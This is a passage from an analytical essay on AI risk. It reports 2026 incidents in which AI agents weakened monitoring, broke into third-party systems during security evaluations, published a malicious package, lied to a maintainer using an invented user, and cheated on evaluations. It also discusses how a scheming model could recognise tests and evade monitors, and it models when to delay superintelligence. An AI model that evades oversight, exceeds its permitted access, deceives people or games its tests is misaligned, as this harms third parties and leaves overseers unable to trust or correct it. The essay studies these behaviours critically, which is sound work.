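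OpenAI couldn't tell from the agent's actions why it had weakened monitoring, and that uncertainty matters more than the number of cases. If monitoring got in the way of a task, the agent would need better training about limits, but an agent trying to avoid being observed would be much more dangerous. The number 19 is also hard to interpret because a more thorough search of the company's records will find more cases. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs OpenAI searched and how many cases its search missed.

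### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to find hidden text on a practice system. They had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to it.

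Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, so the company thought they had attacked real targets by mistake. TechSpot reports that Anthropic described a "failure of operational security" and admitted that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind. After studying the first three more closely, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records, sometimes after changing the evidence available to them, to see whether they would act differently.

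The most worrying results came from Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that real systems then installed. Extra signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so Mythos 5 may have used the idea that it was in a simulation as an excuse. Anthropic accepted that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

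Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When restarted from the original record, it engaged the target about 69% of the time, counting harmless actions such as reading public pages. More evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a clear instruction from the operator cut it to zero. This is fairly encouraging, because developers can give a model clear limits.

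The third case, involving an internal research model, looked best in July because the model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic calling this the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when Anthropic later restarted the model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts, so the original decision was a poor guide to how the model usually behaves in that situation.

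The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but the command to end the task failed because of another mistake in the set-up. The model tried to stop seven more times, but it also went on to enter a third party's system. Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about the others, although the model hardly considered whether it might be harming someone outside the exercise.

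### Whether newer models improved

Anthropic then built simulated versions of such situations to compare its models. In one, a model could complete a security exercise only by going outside the permitted area. In another, agents doing ordinary software work couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of their test environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in the first simulation, and the share in which it tried to cross the boundary in the second.

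| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column is good evidence for trial and error, because the newest models were much less likely than the oldest to try to cross the boundary, even though they were more capable. The first column is less reassuring. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Anthropic may have corrected one unusually bad model without yet improving on its earlier ones. Anthropic warns against reading the ranking too closely, since the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

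The newer models also took severely harmful actions only when they correctly stated that the situation was simulated, so they might behave better when the stakes are real. But Mythos 5 also described a real situation as a simulation, so a model's statement that it is in a test doesn't prove that it would act differently in a real situation.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning. The behaviour did not become more common during training, which suggests the training tasks didn't directly reward it, and adding more alignment tasks made it rarer. Anthropic suspects that reward gaming led to the boundary-crossing. It had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged gaming, and this version carried out parts of a simulated attack modelled on the Hugging Face breach. None of the company's released models that it tested did so.

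That experiment is some of the best evidence for Christiano's argument, because it links a habit learned from faulty rewards to harmful behaviour in a different setting. It also supports the case for trial and error, since a company that knows the cause can remove the faulty tasks. Anthropic says it is doing so, but adds that reducing reward gaming and improving monitoring both get harder as models advance.

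Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. This is harder to reconcile with its 2025 essay, which argued that thorough testing could catch every natural case then known. Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents and thinks other gaps probably remain.

### The October report and the British case

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a larger group of milder cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents further harm of the same kind during testing, but it doesn't explain why the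 models kept going, and customers' agents still need the internet for much of their work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Christiano described the case in his lectures. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the agent lied to a software maintainer and invented another user to make its request look reasonable.

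Anthropic reported no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents, but this finding doesn't cover the British case, which Anthropic planned to assess separately. Anyone who read only the September assessment would get a milder picture of what Mythos 5 could do.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Incidents are rare and each is different, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, comes closer. One of its tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. Across 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs.

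| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two leading public models, have some of the lowest cheating rates in this test, so greater ability doesn't always lead to more cheating. The rates of Google's two models differ nearly eightfold, so cheating doesn't depend only on which company trained a model. Training choices probably explain much of the spread, although the models also differ in size and other ways that the test doesn't control for.

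A low rate could also mean that a model recognises tests or cheats in ways the graders miss. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can recognise a test it has never seen. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warned that its own count of cheating included only what its tools had detected. It also expects that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat.

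Other testers have found cheating to be common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in every one of the AI Security Institute's capability evaluations. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder. Cheating can make a system seem more capable and useful than it is, since an agent that finds the answer by a shortcut may be unable to solve the problem. It can also make the system seem less dangerous than it is.

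### Recklessness and scheming

None of these cases is clear evidence of scheming. In Anthropic's four incidents, the agents kept trying to complete their assigned exercise, and the company found no sign of a wider goal. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish a security exercise is dangerous, but it has no reason to wait years for a better opportunity.

The OpenAI and British cases are closer to scheming because they involved covert cooperation or lies, but even in these cases the agents seem to have deceived people to complete a task. The difference between recklessness and scheming matters for safety because developers can find and correct a reckless agent's faults in ordinary use, whereas a scheming agent would not reveal itself there.

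Recklessness can still lead towards the outcome Christiano fears. He worries about agents that care more about their reward than about what people want, and he doesn't assume they begin with a secret plan. An agent that already lies to finish a task has learned that people can be obstacles. If a later version also learned that developers retrain agents they catch lying, it might start to hide its aims. No public case shows this happening, but it would be a small change in behaviour, so the absence of scheming today is only modestly reassuring.

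The incidents also support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that companies can limit what a system reaches without first aligning it. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its newer live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour in tests. But the company failed to isolate the exercises, and one of its other monitors, which reviews an agent's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Agents inside AI companies are also harder to contain because they need wide access to do research. Some staff at those companies already doubt that they can contain their strongest internal models, and researchers told Mills that some of these models gave misleading accounts of their reasoning.

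### A 1% failure rate across a million tasks

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million long tasks and break an important rule in 10,000 of them, or 1%. If monitors catch 99% of these failures, they will miss 100. Suppose also that one failure in a thousand does serious harm, so 10 of the 10,000 are serious. If monitors catch serious failures as reliably as minor ones, they will miss an average of one serious failure in every ten million tasks.

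If the agents behind serious failures also conceal them, monitors might catch only half of those failures. The company would then miss five serious failures in every million tasks, fifty times as many as if the monitors caught 99% of them. Its usual statistics would hardly change, because the overall failure rate would still be 1% and the monitors would still catch nearly 99% of all failures.

A constant failure rate also becomes more dangerous as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing during a 27-hour task, and the risk per hour stays the same, its chance of failing at least once during a 2,000-hour working year is:

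1 − 0.99^(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 53%

The agent would have to become about 74 times more reliable per hour to keep its chance of failure at 1% on a year-long task. Time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, so developers need large improvements in reliability just to keep the failure rate per task constant.

These calculations treat failures as random accidents. But a scheming system might behave perfectly in 999,999 of a million tasks and use the remaining one to escape human control. Even if the system hid nothing, a company would need about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in a million. That many observed runs would not be enough if the system behaved differently when it thought nobody was checking.

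Searching records afterwards has limits too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million and found no further cases as severe. This wider search is much better evidence, but Claude did the final review of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in its first stage. A reviewer from the same family of models might share the faults it was looking for.

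### What would count as evidence of alignment

Passing tests is good evidence of alignment only if a misaligned system would probably fail them. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. A scheming model would recognise 95% of tests and behave well in them, but give itself away in the others. It would then pass 20 independent tests about 36% of the time. If an aligned model always passes, the chance that a model with a clean record is scheming is:

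(0.1 × 0.36) ÷ (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

If the scheming model recognised 99.9% of tests, it would pass all 20 about 98% of the time. A clean record would lower the researcher's estimate only from 10% to 9.8%. More tests of the same kind would help very little, so the researcher would do better to look for tests the model couldn't recognise.

A model's own account of its aims is weak evidence, because a scheming model would also claim to have good aims. When researchers told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answer, it was more willing to admit that it might have done harm. A falling failure rate is better evidence if developers measure it in situations unlike the ones they used to correct the model. Otherwise, the model may have learned only to handle familiar tests.

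Researchers could learn more by testing whether their audits catch models deliberately trained to be misaligned. One team would train a model to have a hidden harmful aim, and another would examine it alongside ordinary models without knowing which was which. Anthropic proposed a demanding version in which the first team knows every check and tries to build a model that passes them all. If that team succeeded, the checks would be inadequate. If it failed, that would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many more ways than any team could try.

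Evidence from inside a model could help researchers assess systems that recognise tests, because it doesn't depend only on how those systems choose to behave. Researchers would need to read a model's aims from its internal activity and use them to predict what it would do in unfamiliar situations. Current methods are far from this. In the Mythos 5 case, they gave only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

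The most convincing evidence would be a theory of how training produces aims, if the theory kept making correct predictions as models grew stronger. Researchers would state in advance which changes to training would make a model deceptive or honest, and other groups would check the results on models they hadn't helped to build. Anthropic's experiment with reward gaming is a small step in this direction. The company has also agreed to give METR access to its staff and records, initially for eight weeks, so that METR can independently investigate the four incidents. METR can check Anthropic's explanation of what went wrong, but researchers will need to test each new generation of models to find out whether the corrections still work.

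## What extra time buys and what it costs

Today's safety methods may fail on stronger systems, so people need time to find better ones. The time available varies widely by scenario: months if one company uses up its lead, perhaps one to three years under a national effort, about a decade under a deal like the one in *AI 2040*, and possibly several decades under a halt. Waiting also has drawbacks, and some grow the longer it lasts.

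### What people could do with the time

Safety researchers need time to run experiments and to retrain a model when they find it has unwanted aims. Governments need time to pass laws, hire inspectors and build monitoring equipment. Voters and officials need time to see what AI does and decide how much of it they want.

AI can speed up safety research far more than it can speed up building institutions. An AI system could draft a treaty in a minute, but that wouldn't make two governments trust each other's inspectors any sooner. A few months might be enough for some useful safety work but hardly any new institutions. Two years would probably be enough to build the equipment for monitoring data centres and would include at least one US national election, so voters could respond to what they had seen. In a decade, researchers could abandon an approach that had failed and try another, but a policy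 that lasts that long has to survive two or three presidential elections.

### Why months may be too few

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave a reason besides hidden faults why a few months are probably not enough. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design, and these delays add up. Four six-month interruptions would take two years.

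He also expects a "safety tax", meaning that an aligned system may need extra money, computing power or training time, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without. If so, even the best methods won't let anyone build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that people alone probably couldn't finish it even in a decade. He is more hopeful if developers manage to build aligned AI researchers of human ability during that decade. A billion of them, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might plausibly finish in a few years.

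### Early and late delay

The same argument can count against slowing down now. If most of the useful work needs strong AI, both to study and to help with the research, then a year of delay achieves much less before such AI exists than after. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls the burst of progress after strong AI arrives a "safety windfall". Researchers could then test the system itself under controlled conditions instead of guessing from weaker systems.

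In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5% a year before strong AI exists. Once it exists, the work cuts the risk by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year from then on. At these rates, a year of delay before strong AI would lower a 40% risk to 38%, while the first year of delay afterwards would lower it to about 23%. The gains would then shrink quickly, with the risk at 21% after 16 months and still at 16% five years after that.

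Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The argument also assumes that AI becomes very useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to keep. If a system could escape or mislead its developers as soon as it was strong enough to help, a pause at that stage might come too late. This assumption is open to question because some employees of frontier companies already doubt that they can contain their strongest internal models.

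Early delay also helps institutions more than it helps research. Inspectors can practise on systems weaker than a superintelligence, and a government that has never slowed AI development will struggle to organise a pause within weeks. But Bostrom warns that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more. Preparing for a late pause without pausing early avoids much of this problem, but it works only if the people in charge recognise when to pause.

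### What gets worse while people wait

Chips accumulate during a pause unless governments also limit chip production. Kokotajlo estimates that if a deal broke down, the race could resume with ten to a hundred times as much compute as before. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, progress would then be about three to ten times as fast. AI development that would have taken 18 months before the deal would take about two to six months. If the stock of chips tripled every year, a hundredfold increase would take just over four years.

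Better algorithms could accumulate too, and people would have less experience living with the intermediate systems. This is why *AI 2040* has both sides threaten to destroy the data centres built after the deal. A treaty that stopped chip production would address the hardware more directly.

Agreements also break down over time. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. START and its successor, New START, together lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, little more than two years after it took effect. If an AI deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Alexander concludes that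 the two countries in an AI deal should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

Smaller actors catch up in the meantime, as covert projects advance and training gets cheaper. Other dangers remain, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which an aligned superintelligence might help prevent. Alexander worries about these much less than about dangerous AI within five years. But safety work lowers the risk from AI as the other risks mount, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. He thinks this point is decades rather than centuries away.

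Supporters of speed stress the loss of AI's benefits most. How much is lost depends on what people are allowed to do with AI during the delay. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035 under the slowdown in *AI 2040*, because AI systems at the level of top human experts would be working on medicine throughout. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A halt at today's level of AI would give up more of these benefits than the *AI 2040* slowdown would.

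### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Kokotajlo compares even his own plan to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his paper, he asks how long people should wait if all that matters is the length and quality of the lives of those already alive. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* view. He leaves the interests of future generations for possible later work.

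He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine ends ageing and everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching at once is then better than never launching, for a risk of failure *x*, if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

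Since waiting could make the launch safer, Bostrom then assumes the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying at a rate of 2.5% a year. The table lists some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
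| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

Some of Bostrom's refinements to his basic model greatly change the best waiting time for someone who expects very little safety progress, but they change it much less for someone who expects steady progress. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait returns to zero. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year,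 the same changes move the best wait only between about 7 and 11 years.

When Bostrom includes the safety windfall, the best pause after strong AI arrives usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In some versions of his model, people can also choose how fast to reach that point, and it is then often best to get there quickly and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Many of the best pauses end exactly when one of his assumed periods of faster progress ends, so their length largely reflects the schedule he chose.

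He also considers using safety tests to decide when to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Riskier systems are more likely to fail his tests, but that might not be true of a scheming system that recognised them.

Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. That is less than a third of the rate he assumes. The rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but a delay of a few years would lead to fewer deaths than the model implies.

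### Replies to Bostrom

Most critics object to what the model leaves out. In the discussion published with the paper, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was only working out what the person-affecting view would imply as one part of a more complicated view, not defending it as the whole truth. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever exist.

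One reader tested how much the omission matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait then grows from eight months to 11 years. The remaining risk falls from about 19% to 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years. This is the most telling reply because it keeps Bostrom's model and shows that even modest concern for the future removes most of the reason to hurry.

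As long as safety work succeeds, each year of progress lowers the risk and shortens the best remaining wait by a year. Another reader was therefore mistaken to object that the best wait would still be three years every year, so people who followed the model would never launch. Bostrom does see a political version of this danger, in which those in charge always have their own reasons to wait a little longer and a short pause becomes a permanent ban.

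Other readers complained that he gives too little weight to extending life without superintelligence, or to the possibility that only the rich would get the new treatments. His own figures partly support the first complaint. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary medicine brought death rates down to those of healthy young adults.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom writes that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but Kulveit had expected people to use it to justify acceleration. Jack Clark, a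 co-founder of Anthropic, presented the argument in roughly that way in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), where he headed the summary with the words "so we should go for it".

### A toy model of delay

A simpler model makes it easier to see where people disagree. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe starts at *r* and halves with every *h* years of delay, while each year of delay costs *c*, measured on the same scale as the risk. After a delay of *T* years, the total loss is:

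r × 2^(−T/h) + cT

The best delay is the point at which another year would lower the risk by exactly as much as it cost:

T = h × log₂(r ln 2 ÷ (hc))

If the formula gives a negative number, it is best not to wait. If the starting risk is 40% and halves every three years, a delay of six months lowers it to 36%, two years to 25%, and ten years to 4%. If each year of delay does as much harm as one percentage point of risk, ten years is the best of these delays. If each year does as much harm as five points, a ten-year delay is worse than none, because it does 50 points of harm and lowers the risk by only 36.

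| Assumption | *r* | *h* | *c* | Best delay | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is cheap | 40% | 3 years | 1% | 9.6 years | 4% |
| Delay is expensive | 40% | 3 years | 5% | 2.7 years | 22% |
| The starting risk is twice as high | 80% | 3 years | 1% | 12.6 years | 4% |
| Safety work is slow | 40% | 10 years | 1% | 14.7 years | 14% |
| Safety work is very slow | 40% | 30 years | 1% | None | 40% |
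| Delay costs almost nothing | 40% | 3 years | 0.1% | 19.6 years | 0.4% |

The dispute over how likely today's methods are to fail, represented by the starting risk *r*, gets the most attention, but it affects the best delay less than one might expect. Doubling *r* always adds *h* years to that delay, so people who put the risk at 40% and 80% would differ by only three years if they agreed about everything else.

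People who disagree about how hard alignment is, or how much AI can help with it, will choose different values for the halving time *h*. MIRI's researchers expect a high risk and slow progress, and they think the harm from waiting is small compared with extinction. If the risk starts at 95% and halves every 20 years, and each year of delay brings a loss of 0.1%, the best delay is about a century. With a starting risk of 5% that halves every three years, and a loss of 2% a year, it is best not to wait.

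People can disagree about the yearly cost *c* because they disagree about facts or about values. The factual questions are how quickly agreements decay, how dangerous the rest of the world is, and how many benefits people can have without superintelligence. The value question is whose lives count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might count every death that superintelligence could have prevented, which makes *c* fairly large. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, the main cost is the chance that another disaster ends humanity during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which models the same trade-off, likewise implies that selfish developers should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. Spreading safety methods might not always reduce the danger, because such developers might respond by launching sooner.

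The toy model treats every year of delay as equally useful, although a year after strong AI arrives may be worth several years before. It assumes risk can fall to zero, but some dangers, such as a small group misusing an aligned system, may not shrink with more alignment research. It also fixes the length of the delay in advance, although people could change their plans as they learn from each year's results. Finally, it adds up early deaths, lost wealth and human extinction as if everyone agreed on how to compare them.

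It also assumes that a delay lasts as long as planned. Suppose that the two countries agree to wait ten years, that there is a 40% chance of the deal collapsing first, and that the race which follows carries the original 40% risk. The expected risk is then:

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 40% ≈ 18%

This is more than four times the 4% that the simple formula gives, and it could be even higher because the new race would start with more chips. A government planning a long delay would therefore benefit from doing as much of the safety work as possible in the first few years.
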